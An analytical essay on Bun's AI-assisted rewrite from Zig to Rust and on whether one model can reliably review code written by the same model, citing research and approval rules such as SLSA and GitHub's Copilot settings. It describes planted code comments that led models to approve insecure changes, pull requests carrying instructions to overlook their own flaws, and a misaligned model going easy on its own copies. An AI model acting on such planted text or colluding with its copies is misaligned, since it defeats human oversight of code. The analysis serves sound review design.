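By July 8 the team knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in Zig and broke in Rust, and had fixed all of them. Several came from lines that look the same in the two languages but behave differently. In one case, a single line both added a file to a list and checked the result. Rust drops that type of check from finished builds to save time, so it also dropped the step that added the file. As a result, the feature failed for users even though it worked on developers' machines. Two sessions or two people comparing the versions side by side could easily miss this.

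Another regression is harder to excuse because it was noted in the code. The Zig code set aside space for long file names in blocks of 2,048. Claude wrote 64 in the Rust version, with a comment describing the number as a stand-in until a later phase, but nobody replaced it, and the reviewers and tests missed it. The smaller blocks cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit. Reaching the limit also exposed an old error, carried over from Zig, that could write past the end of a list. Rust at least stopped the program when this happened, whereas the Zig build that most Mac and Linux users ran would have carried on and written to the wrong memory.

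Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixes, compared with the 19 regressions it introduced. The fixed bugs range from leaks and crashes to help text in the wrong color. One bug leaked about 3 MB every time Bun bundled a project's files. After 2,000 bundles, the old version used 6,745 MB of memory and the new one used 609 MB. The team had abandoned an earlier fix in Zig because they were not confident enough to merge it.

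The comparison favors the rewrite, but the result was less clear than 128 to 19 makes it look. Bun's team made both counts and weighted neither by severity. In July, only Claude Code users and people who had chosen to install a preview could find regressions.

Some of the improvements also had little to do with Rust. Sumner measured web servers running 3% to 5% faster and attributes the gain to an optimization that works across Rust and C++. Kelley (2026) replies in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Zig had supported this optimization for as long as Bun had existed. By August, Bun was using 13% to 48% less memory in a set of server tests, and Claude Code's typical processor use had dropped from 5.8% to 2.5%. jarred and colleagues credit much of this to changes in how Bun manages memory and schedules its cleanup, which the team could presumably have made in Zig. Perhaps the team would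 not otherwise have done this work, but it is not evidence that Claude translated the code accurately.

### The release and what broke afterwards

Claude Code's users were running the Rust version from June 17, about nine weeks before Bun's users got a stable release. Willison (2026) searched the installed program and concluded in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now* that the code was running "in production across millions of different devices". He agreed with Sumner that "Boring is good". People would have noticed if the translation had been badly broken in the parts that Claude Code uses.

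Bun's other users had a frustrating wait for the rewrite. Sumner announced in June that version 1.4 would ship on July 7, but it didn't. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists later assurances, including one on August 7 that a single pull request remained and one on August 17 that the release would come "tomorrow". The stable version came out on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge. The delays were badly communicated, but they are some evidence against the worry that a vendor will ship its model's code too readily. Anthropic had good reason to want a quick, well-publicized release, yet it let several dates pass without one.

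According to the release notes, over 2,900 issues have been fixed since version 1.3.0, a total that includes months of work in Zig. Willison noticed that the notes "downplayed" the rewrite, which comes last in an opening paragraph full of new features.

Later versions followed quickly. *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) fixed 202 issues on September 4. The next day, *Bun v1.4.2* (dylan, 2026) repaired two faults that 1.4.1 had introduced. One was a leak. The other made Bun give two variables the same name when it bundled a program, which stopped projects using Elysia, a popular web framework, from loading. In other programs, the same fault could produce code that ran normally but computed the wrong answer. These were new mistakes, not translation errors, so they are better evidence about the pace of work after the rewrite than about the rewrite itself.

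In October the team added a type checker, which looks for inconsistencies in TypeScript code, by porting one from Microsoft. According to *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026), it passes all 51,210 of TypeScript's own conformance checks. The team also deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and compared the errors it reported with those from Microsoft's checker, down to the line and column. Outsiders had written both the tests and the program that supplied the right answers, which was a better arrangement than Bun had for the main rewrite.

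Trigger.dev, an outside company that runs other people's background tasks, moved to Bun 1.4.4 in October. In *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, Allam (2026), the company's chief technology officer, reports 41% less memory per container and 18% faster starts, averaged over 20 runs of each version. But the old setup also ran Node.js alongside an earlier Bun, so dropping Node.js probably explains part of the saving. Allam also warned of an unfixed regression in Bun's support for HTTP/2, a protocol that some Google Cloud tools rely on, and told affected customers to stay on the old version for now. The company will reject new deployments of that version from January 5, 2027.

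エンジニアノート, a Japanese programming blog, tested two small projects in November. Its *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026) reports four things that broke between the last Zig version and 1.4.4, then the newest release. In one case, a command that used to return all the waiting data now returned a single piece, so a program could continue with only part of its input. All four had simple fixes and look like deliberate changes. Neither account describes the widespread failure that critics had feared.

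### What Sumner disclosed, and when

According to Willison, Sumner had been promising a full account of the rewrite since May 9. He published it on July 8, eight weeks after the merge and about a month after Cherny had used the rewrite to promote Claude Code. Until then, people could read the code but could not learn what it had cost or how Sumner had checked it. When heise covered the merge in May, it pointed out that outsiders could not work out the price of a similar project because Sumner had not said how many tokens the rewrite took.

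There are two compatible explanations for the delay. Gergely Orosz met Sumner at Anthropic's headquarters shortly before the post appeared. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, he says Sumner was reluctant to go into detail because US export controls had taken Fable out of service. Kelley suspects that the team spent the time on unrelated improvements that would make the rewrite look better.

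When the post did appear, it was candid, and it included much that a company interested only in advertising would have left out. It opens by disclosing that Anthropic owns Bun, that Sumner and others on the team work at Anthropic, and that he used a pre-release model for much of the rewrite. It then details the token counts, the false starts and several of the regressions, including the embarrassing 64.

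### Critics and defenders

Kelley's criticism is the most technical and the angriest. He created Zig and runs its development, so he has an interest in showing that Bun's bugs were not the language's fault. Sumner also donated $60,000 a year to the Zig Software Foundation, but the payments stopped after Anthropic bought Bun. Kelley says the foundation had expected this and was relieved to see Bun go because it considered Bun's code an embarrassment to Zig.

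His best argument is to ask why, if Bun's test suite was good enough to validate a million lines of "unreviewed slop", the Zig version had so many bugs that the same suite had missed. "Unreviewed" is unfair unless only human review counts, but the question is a good one. The suite could show that the new Bun behaved like the old one only where somebody had written a test, and the 19 regressions are cases outside those tests where the two differed. Sumner would presumably reply that he also relied on the compiler, the reviewers and a translation that stayed close to the original.

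They also disagree about whether the team was fuzzing Bun before the rewrite. Sumner writes that it was already doing so around the clock. Kelley says the whole team told him on calls that they were not fuzzing anything, and he calls Sumner's claim an apparent fabrication. They may be talking about different periods, and dated records of the fuzzing would settle the disagreement.

In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026), a developer, tries to check whether the work was finished. By July 27, Bun had gone 11 weeks without a stable release, and the number of open pull requests from its Claude Code bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Lockwood argues that Sumner's $165,000 price leaves out the test servers, the Anthropic employees and everything Claude did after the merge, and that if work continued at $10,000 a day, the total would be approaching $800,000. The daily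 figure is a guess, but the objection is sound, because the price covers the work up to the merge and anyone budgeting for a similar project would need the cost of getting to a release. More broadly, Lockwood advises being wary of claims that support a company's valuation, but concedes that Bun's team never said the whole job was done for $165,000.

Piirainen has less obvious reason to be hostile. He had wanted Bun to succeed since its first release in 2022, had switched all his development to it, and had built his own products with it. By August he counted more than 5,000 open pull requests and, in a single month, 15,800 commits (saved changes) from the bot compared with 790 from Sumner. He suspected that Anthropic had settled on Rust early and used the memory bugs as an excuse, and wrote that the rewrite felt like "an Anthropic ad". The leak figures suggest that the bugs were more than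 an excuse, but a rewrite can both fix real bugs and serve as an advertisement. Piirainen also complained that he never saw Sumner seriously consider a disciplined cleanup in Zig. Sumner's admission that he had planned one and didn't want to do it partly supports that complaint.

The defenders have interests too. Sumner quotes an engineer at Prisma, a database company, who tested the Rust version against memory leaks and a connection failure that had affected the old one. The engineer found that it "handled them perfectly". Prisma had a real problem and ran its own test, but Bun chose which customer to quote. Trigger.dev was promoting a new option in its own service. Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, called the price "an incredible deal" in a comment quoted by Gergely Orosz, but noted that he had not verified the figure. Orosz, whose account is favorable,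 adds conditions that many companies could not meet: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing whether the rewrite will work.

### Which checks were independent

The compiler and the tests were independent of Claude's judgment, since no model could change their results by argument. But Anthropic's employees ran them, decided what to do about failures and reported the results, so the checks were not independent of the company.

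| Check | What determined the result | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewing sessions for each change | Claude's judgment | Anthropic |
| Bun's test suite | Existing tests, some of them altered | Anthropic |
| Rust compiler | Rules of the language, except in unsafe code | Anthropic |
| Partial reading of the code | Sumner's judgment | Anthropic |
| 11 rounds of security review | Claude Code Security | Anthropic |
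| Fuzzing | Observed failures | Anthropic |
| Comparison with old Bun and Node.js | Differences in output | Anthropic |
| Search of the installed Claude Code | File names and version number | Willison |
| Prisma's trial | Known failures of the old version | Prisma |
| Memory and start times | Measurements of a small task | Trigger.dev |
| Upgrade of two small projects | Whether they still worked | Japanese blog |

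Anthropic ran all the checks before the merge. Outside checks came later and were narrow. Willison established that the Rust code was in Claude Code, but not that it was correct, and others tested only the features they needed. Neither Sumner's post nor the release notes mention a security audit by an outside firm. Anyone can easily verify Anthropic's claim that the tests pass by downloading the code and rerunning them, but it would be much harder for an outsider to find another placeholder that the tests do not cover.

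## Can a model check code written by the same model?

The Bun rewrite doesn't show how many bugs Claude misses when it reviews its own code. Experiments can be more informative, because researchers can find out which code is wrong before they ask a model to review it.

In same-model review, another session of the model that wrote the code checks it. This review can fail because of self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. It can also fail because of correlated errors, which are mistakes that two reviewers make on the same items more often than by chance.

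Suppose a model has incorrectly learned that a library measures time in seconds instead of milliseconds, and it writes code using the wrong unit. A lenient reviewer might notice that something looks odd and let it pass, but even a strict reviewer would miss the problem if it had learned the same error. Reviewing the code in a fresh session, which has not seen the author's reasoning, can make the reviewer less lenient, but it doesn't remove the error because both sessions run the same model.

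### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of the defects in some code. If their misses are independent, both will miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If they tend to overlook the same defects, the share that both miss is

m² + r·m(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss a share m of defects, the share they both miss is m² when their misses are independent (correlation r = 0) and m when their misses are identical (r = 1). For values of r in between, it is m² + r × m(1 − m). With m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, that gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, so the two reviewers together miss 12% of defects.

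The first reviewer misses 20 of every 100 defects. An independent second reviewer would catch 16 of those 20, but one whose misses correlate with the first reviewer's at r = 0.5 would catch only 8.

Leniency instead raises the second reviewer's own miss rate. When the reviewers have different miss rates, m₁ and m₂, the share that both miss is m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)). The numbers in the table are invented, and the first reviewer's miss rate is fixed at 20%.

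| Second reviewer | Its miss rate | r | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, lenient | 40% | 0.5 | 18% |
| Same model, fresh session | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Weaker model from another company | 30% | 0.2 | 10% |
| Equally good and independent | 20% | 0 | 4% |

In this example, removing the leniency lowers the figure from 18% to 12%. Lowering it further to 4% requires a reviewer that makes different mistakes. The weaker model does slightly better than the fresh session, even though it misses more defects on its own.

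Running many sessions of the same model has limited value for the same reason. If one defect in nine is invisible to the model in every session, and each session misses a random 10% of the rest, then each session misses 20% and two together miss 12%, as before. A third session lowers that to 11.2%, and more sessions can't lower it below 11.1%. Adding one independent reviewer with a 20% miss rate to the first two sessions would lower the combined miss rate to 2.4%.

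### What a fresh session fixes

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the setting of a review affects a model's rating of its own code. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic. The researchers gave models real bug reports from open-source projects, had them write fixes, and ran the projects' tests to see which fixes worked. Each model then rated the correctness of its own fix in the same reply, in answer to a follow-up question, or in a new conversation where the fix appeared as something the user had supplied.

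In a new conversation, GPT-5 would rate a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time (a measure called AUROC). The figure fell to 92% when it gave the rating in answer to a follow-up question, and to 89% when it gave the rating in the same reply as the fix. Most of the drop came from broken fixes, which a reviewer most needs to rate correctly. Their ratings rose more than those of working fixes.

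The researchers also planted comments in the code that posed as maintainers' notes and encouraged insecure practices. They kept the cases in which the model had followed the bad advice and asked a model whether to approve the resulting change. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a change when it was judging its own earlier turn. In a test with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just sent the email itself.

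The problem seems to come from having produced the code earlier in the same conversation, not from knowing who wrote it. When the researchers presented an insecure change in a new conversation and told the model it had written the change, the average risk rating typically moved by less than half a point out of ten. Giving the model more room to reason did not reliably help.

The remedy, which Khullar and colleagues recommend, is simply to move the code to a new context before asking for a judgment. This costs more than asking in the same conversation, where the model can reuse computation it has already done. A company that wants cheap reviews therefore has some reason to choose the worse method. It could also wrongly conclude that this method is safe if it tests its reviewer on a fixed collection of other people's code. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 99% when it judged GPT-5's fixes, even when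 the researchers made them look like its own earlier work.

In a new conversation, GPT-5 could nearly always tell its own broken fixes from its working ones. The 99% figure is therefore also evidence against the most pessimistic view of same-model review. However, the bug reports are public, so GPT-5's training data may have included the accepted fixes, which could have helped it. Ranking fixes well is also easier than choosing a threshold for approving them. The tasks were short, and the study did not cover reviews that follow hours of work by an agent.

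### Whether models prefer their own code

A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from general writing tasks. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. A panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers even more often, 54.5% of the time, which suggests that Qwen was not favoring itself. The paper therefore measures self-preference by subtracting the rate at which the panel prefers a model's answers from the rate at which the model prefers them itself. By this measure, an early version of Llama with 8 billion parameters favored itself by 21.6 percentage points, and a version with 70 billion by only 0.4.

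Some newer models favor their own answers, while others do the opposite. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of answers that two other models had scored as about equally good. They counted how often each model chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written the pair. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat favored its own answers by 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, choosing its own answer in 19% of pairs against a baseline of 42%. Contrary to Chen's results, more capable models were not reliably less biased. Only 3% of the tasks involved code, so Claude's bias against its own answers may not extend to programming.

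*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) is the most careful test of this for code. Models solved short Python problems and then judged pairs of solutions without being told which model had written each one. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's 63.4% of the time. This difference of 11.8 percentage points was the only clear self-preference among the four pairings tested, and a difference in correctness did not explain it.

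Documentation explained much of Claude's preference for its own code. Claude usually included a docstring, a short description at the top of a function, and DeepSeek usually did not. When only one of the two solutions had a docstring, Claude chose that one 84% of the time. It also favored documented code when comparing solutions by Gemini and DeepSeek, neither of which was its own. When the researchers removed comments, docstrings and type annotations (notes on what kind of data each part expects) and gave local variables neutral names, Claude's preference for its own code fell from +11.8 points to −1.1.

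The models also could not recognize their own work. When shown one solution and asked whether they had written it, they were right 49% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5 did not claim to have written any of the 1,668 solutions it saw. A small program trained for the task could still tell GPT-5's stripped code from another model's more than 90% of the time, so the code contained clues that the models did not use. The main limits are that solutions averaged only 7 to 20 lines and that most of the judges were small or fast models.

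The fact that taste was the cause should only partly reassure a vendor, because in same-model review the author and the reviewer always have the same taste. If Claude tends to write thorough documentation and to trust code that has it, it will be too easy on well-documented mistakes, whether or not it knows who made them. Removing comments before review would help, but reviewers also use comments to understand what the author was trying to do, and looking for mismatches between comments and code is a good way to find bugs.

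Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, compared the effect of authorship with other influences. They gave a GPT judge pairs of programs, one right and one wrong, and attached a note to the right one. When the note attributed that program to the judge's own model family, accuracy barely changed, from 79.98% to 79.92%. When the judge chose between two tests instead, the same note lowered accuracy from 77.46% to 74.52%, whereas favoritism would have raised it.

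Other notes had a much larger effect. Describing the right program as a refined revision raised the GPT judge's accuracy to 89.20%, and describing it as long and detailed lowered it to 70.04%. The researchers also attached the notes to the wrong program in tests with a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. It chose correctly 87% of the time when the right program was described as refined and 17% of the time when the wrong program was. Coding agents normally describe their changes when they submit them, and a confident description could sway a reviewer more than the author's name. An easy precaution is to withhold the description from the reviewer, much as Sumner withheld the author's reasoning from Bun's adversarial reviewers.

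An earlier experiment found that one model slightly preferred its own code. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge whether 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions were correct. For each judge and author, they calculated a bias coefficient, which is the share of functions the judge approved minus the share that passed their tests. GPT-4-turbo, the best of the eight judges but now an old model, scored 0.41 on its own Java functions and between 0.19 and 0.35 on those of the other models. It overrated all the models' code, and its own most, though the researchers classed the effect size as negligible. The other four judges they considered reliable showed no such tendency.

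GPT-4-turbo scored −0.47 on functions that people had written, meaning that it rejected 47% of the correct ones. The score could not be above zero, because the researchers had already excluded every human function that failed its tests, leaving none for the model to overrate. A negative score therefore does not prove that models are prejudiced against human programmers. GPT-4-turbo did treat human code more harshly, however, as it rejected only 28% of all correct Java functions. Crupi and colleagues suggest that this is because human code looks less natural to a model.

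Together, these experiments make self-preference in code review look like a modest problem that vendors can mostly fix. Reviewing the code in a fresh session removes the largest effect measured so far, and hiding or standardizing the presentation removes much of the rest.

### Errors that models share

Correlated errors are harder to fix, and researchers have studied them less in code. The largest body of evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the second, which offered more options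 per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

On the second leaderboard, being from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to two models' agreement, and sharing a base architecture added another 7.6. On the first, which included many commercial models, being from the same company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. The researchers estimated that two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on about 13.5 points more of their shared errors than two average models did. Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), used a different measure that also accounts for the models' confidence, and they too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

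Having a rival's best model review the code gives a vendor less independence than it might hope for. The most capable models are the reviewers a vendor would want, but they are also the most likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

Shared errors can also look like favoritism. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers as the answer key for grading other models. The graders inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially some from their own company, because a grader accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. Since the inflation comes from shared errors rather than loyalty, telling the grader to be impartial would not reduce it.

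These percentages cannot be used directly in the formula for missed defects, because Kim and colleagues began with questions that both models got wrong, while r depends on how often both go wrong. They also compared different models, not two sessions of the same model.

Another part of *Bias in the Loop* allows a rough estimate of the correlation between a model's errors in two separate sessions. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the same pairs of programs in two sessions. Its verdicts differed 16.4% of the time, and its error rate, averaged over both orders of presentation, was about 28.5%. Because there are only two possible answers, the sessions disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. The disagreement rate therefore equals 2m(1 − m)(1 − r), where m is the error rate and r is the correlation between the sessions' errors. Solving for r gives about 0.6.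 The same calculation gives roughly 0.75 for judging repairs to faulty code and 0.35 for judging tests.

These estimates are fragile because the model answered in the required form less than half the time, and because picking the better of two programs is easier than finding an unknown bug in one. But they suggest that r = 0.5 is a reasonable planning assumption until someone measures it for a leading model. They also show that a second session has some value, since it does not just repeat the first.

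### People share errors too

Human reviewers would not bring r down to zero. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and putting the versions' outputs to a vote. The plan depended on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simulated missile-defense system. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it.

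Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and in the worst cases eight did. These shared failures were far more common than chance would produce, so the researchers rejected the assumption of independence with great confidence. Programmers who had never spoken to one another had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

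Some of the correlation between reviewers' errors comes from the task. A subtle defect is hard for everybody to find, and replacing Claude with GPT or a person will not make it obvious. A different reviewer can remove only the additional overlap that comes from shared training. Models also learned to program largely from human code, so they have presumably picked up some of people's misconceptions.

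### Planted bugs and overly strict reviewers

How well a reviewer does also depends on where the bugs come from. In the experiment by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo approved 50% of the incorrect Java functions, all of them written by models. The researchers then took functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had correctly approved and used a tool to insert a bug into each. Each model rejected at least 88% of the faulty versions.

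Part of that improvement came from a tendency to reject altered code, whether or not it had a bug. When the researchers rewrote the same functions without changing what they did, GPT-4-turbo wrongly rejected 21% of the Java versions and 36% of the Python ones. The functions were also probably easier to judge, since the models had already judged them correctly. Still, a bug that a tool inserts into good code is likely to look out of place, while a bug that a model writes by mistake fits the model's interpretation of how the program should work. A vendor that tests its reviewer on planted bugs will probably overestimate how well it catches the model's own.

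In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) measured the drawbacks of telling a reviewer that misses bugs to look harder. They assembled more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a faulty one, and asked five models whether the code met its requirements. Some prompts asked only for a yes or no, some also asked for an explanation, and some asked for both an explanation and a correction.

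On HumanEval, a widely used set of small programming problems, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of correct solutions when it had to answer only yes or no. When it also had to explain and fix any problem, it wrongly rejected 73.2%, while the share of faulty solutions it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero. With the same change, Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejections rose from 26.2% to 36.0% and its false approvals fell from 2.4% to 0.6%. On a larger set of problems, asking GPT-4o for an explanation eliminated 19 false approvals but created 267 false rejections.

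Nearly half of the wrongful rejections across all models cited a supposed flaw in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would make the program fail. Another 14% cited a requirement that didn't exist. An engineer who has to investigate hundreds of imaginary faults will start to ignore the reports, including those of real faults.

Jin and Chen propose a sensible remedy. If the reviewer thinks the code is wrong, it should supply a corrected version, and the system should run both versions against tests. If the original passes and the correction makes no difference or breaks something, the complaint was probably mistaken. The decision depends on what the programs do, though only in the situations the tests cover.

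### Which second check to add

Another session of the same model is enough to review many routine changes. It works best for slips the model would catch on a second look, such as a swapped variable or a forgotten case. The review should take place in a new conversation that includes the code and its requirements but not the first session's defense of the code. If the change is easy to undo and a failure would do little harm, a more independent review may not be worth paying for.

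A model from another company is more useful when the code depends on assumptions that could be wrong, such as how a library behaves or what an ambiguous request means. Because it was trained differently, it may make different assumptions, and an engineer can check the points where the two models disagree. Using another company's model is also a reasonable precaution against the more speculative risk that a misaligned model (one with goals its developer did not intend) might deliberately be lenient when reviewing code written by its own copies.

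However, products from different companies may use the same model. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no announced connection between the two. Amazon's Kiro relies largely on Anthropic's models, so if a vendor uses Kiro to check code written by Claude, the checker could also be Claude.

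The vendor can measure the benefit before paying for it. It could collect defects that tests, users and engineers found in code its model wrote, show each candidate reviewer the original code, and record which defects each one misses. These records give every term in the formula except r, which the vendor can calculate from the number of defects both reviewers missed. The collection should include defects caught at every stage, because using only those the vendor's own reviewer had already missed would make that reviewer look worse than it is.

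When a mistake could be serious and all the models might make it, the vendor needs a check that does not rely on a model's judgment. In the example of seconds and milliseconds, a test that runs the program against the real library will expose the error even if every model makes it. But the test's expected result has to come from a source other than the model that wrote the code. If that model supplied the expected result, or replaced the library with an imitation that also counts in seconds, the test will pass despite the error.

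Compilers and formal proofs are stricter, but each catches only some errors. A compiler can rule out certain mistakes throughout a program, such as using the wrong type of data, but it would accept a time in the wrong unit if both units are stored as ordinary numbers. A formal proof can show that code meets a precise specification for every possible input, but not that the specification describes what users need. If the model that wrote the code also wrote the specification, both may reflect the same misunderstanding of the request.

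People help most with that last kind of error. An engineer may know that a customer depends on an odd behavior, or that a requirement was a mistake, even if nobody has written this down where a model could read it.

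## Who may approve the code

A reviewer who finds a defect can stop it only if the author needs the reviewer's approval. Many organizations therefore practice separation of duties, the rule that nobody may both make a change and approve it. In a bank, for example, the clerk who enters a large payment cannot also release it. The second person may catch an honest mistake, and a dishonest clerk would need an accomplice.

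A company that uses coding agents can formally follow the rule that a change's author and reviewer must be different, yet gain little from it. Suppose an engineer asks one Claude session to write a change and another to review it. The second session may catch bugs, and the log will list a separate author and reviewer. But the engineer wrote the instructions for both sessions and can rerun the review until it reports no problems.

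### Three kinds of independence

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard whose current edition is IEEE (2025), helps to compare reviewers more precisely. It covers verification and validation of systems, software and hardware, which means checking that a product meets its requirements and serves its users' needs. *Definition of IV&V*, a page from Malaysia's government digital department, Jabatan Digital Negara, explains that for independent verification and validation, the organization doing the checking must be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer.

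Reviewers are technically independent if they took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem, preferably with their own tools. They are managerially independent if a separate organization decides what to examine and how, and can report its findings without the developer's permission. They are financially independent if the developer does not control the review budget, so it cannot end an awkward review by cutting the funding.

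| Reviewer | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model in a new session | Weak, because the training is the same | None | None |
| A rival's model, run by the vendor | Better, though models share some errors | None | Little, because the vendor pays and can cancel |
| An employee of the vendor | Good, if the employee had no part in the change | Limited, even on a separate team | None |
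| An outside firm | Good, if it uses its own staff and tools | Good, if it chooses what to examine and may report freely | Partial, if the vendor pays |

Switching to a rival's model mainly improves technical independence. The vendor still writes the prompt, picks which changes to send and decides what to do about the findings.

An outside firm can lose its advantages too. If its staff give the code to Claude and forward the answer, the vendor has bought another review by the same model. A firm that wants its contract renewed may also hesitate to delay a release. A volume from the National Academies Press warns that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to reduce independent checking just when more is needed. To prevent such cuts, someone other than the vendor, such as a group of large customers, would have to control the review budget.

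Independence is also different from competence. Sumner knew Bun better than an auditor could after a month, and an independent firm might miss a defect that he would see at once. For a serious change, it makes sense to have both an insider who knows the code and an outsider with no stake in it.

### What the standards require

PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, applies to companies that handle card data. Under requirement 6.2.3.1 of version 4.0.1, as reproduced by WithPCI, a company that reviews its custom code manually must use "individuals other than the originating code author" who know how to review code and write it securely. Management must also review and approve the changes before release. A person with formal responsibility for releases counts as management, provided that person neither wrote nor reviewed the code.

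An AI agent probably cannot be the reviewer under this requirement, because the accompanying notes refer to knowledgeable personnel. But the requirement covers only manual reviews, and its parent requirement, 6.2.3, allows companies to review code manually, automatically or both, as WithPCI also shows. A company that relied entirely on an AI reviewer could argue that it performs no manual reviews and so does not need a second individual. An assessor might reject this argument, but the wording does not rule it out.

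Another gap is that if Claude is "the originating code author", the engineer who asked for the change is a different individual and could review it. That would defeat much of the purpose of review, because an engineer who misunderstood what customers needed will see nothing wrong with code that does exactly what they asked.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for protecting software from tampering. At its highest *Source* level, a change to a protected branch, such as the main body of code, must be "agreed to by two or more trusted persons prior to submission". A trusted person is "a human who is authorized by the organization" to propose and approve changes, so an AI agent cannot be one of the two. If an engineer uploads Claude's code, a second authorized person must review it, and if the agent uploads the code itself, two authorized people must. The approval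 must cover the final version, including any edits from the review.

SLSA lets an organization exempt a "trusted robot", meaning automation authorized to act in explicitly defined contexts. Its examples are bots that move code between repositories and Dependabot, which updates the outside packages a project uses. SLSA requires that nobody be able to influence the robot's identity or codebase unilaterally. A general coding agent such as Claude fits this description poorly, because a single engineer can redirect its work with one sentence, even if that engineer can't alter the program that runs it.

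DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities accept for aircraft software, requires more of the verification to be independent when a failure would have worse consequences. Verification is independent when someone other than the item's developer does it. The definition also allows a tool to do work equivalent to a person's verification, so an AI reviewer could in principle count as independent. However, if nobody checks the tool's output, the developer generally has to show that the tool is reliable enough for that use, through a process called tool qualification. This would be hard for a general-purpose model whose answers vary from one session to the next. Having an agent write the code changes little, since a person or qualified tool other than the developer still has to do the independent verification. It is less clear whether the engineer who directed the agent counts as the developer.

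### GitHub's rule for the person who assigned the task

GitHub, the most widely used site for hosting code, restricts whose approval counts when its own coding agent, Copilot, writes the code. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a person who asks Copilot for a pull request may approve it, but that approval does not count toward the number the repository requires, so someone else has to approve it as well. In effect, GitHub treats the person who assigned the task as a co-author.

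This protects only repositories that require approvals. Where none are necessary, the person who assigned the task can merge the result alone.

In late summer 2026 GitHub also changed who the other reviewer could be. On August 27 GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot's automatic reviews could fully review pull requests opened by Copilot's own cloud agent, which had previously received a more limited review. Five days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators could let Copilot's approval satisfy the requirement "the same way a teammate's approval would", in the words of GitHub's documentation. The feature is off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and GitHub withdraws the approval if anyone adds new commits.

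Together, the two changes might let one person assign a task to Copilot, get Copilot's approval and merge the code. The September announcement does not specify whether Copilot's approval counts on a pull request that Copilot opened. If it does, GitHub would count the approval of the product that wrote the code but not that of the only person involved.

Whoever writes a change may also be able to influence its review. Copilot takes a repository's custom review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change. This lets a team test new instructions before merging them, but a pull request could also include an instruction to overlook its own flaws. Administrators who turn on Copilot's approvals would be wise not to let it approve changes to the instruction files.

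GitHub had already made another human check optional in March. When Copilot pushes changes, a person normally has to approve the automated workflows that build and test them, because those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub lets administrators remove that step (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). It acknowledges the risk and says the check slows testing.

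### How Anthropic reviews its own code

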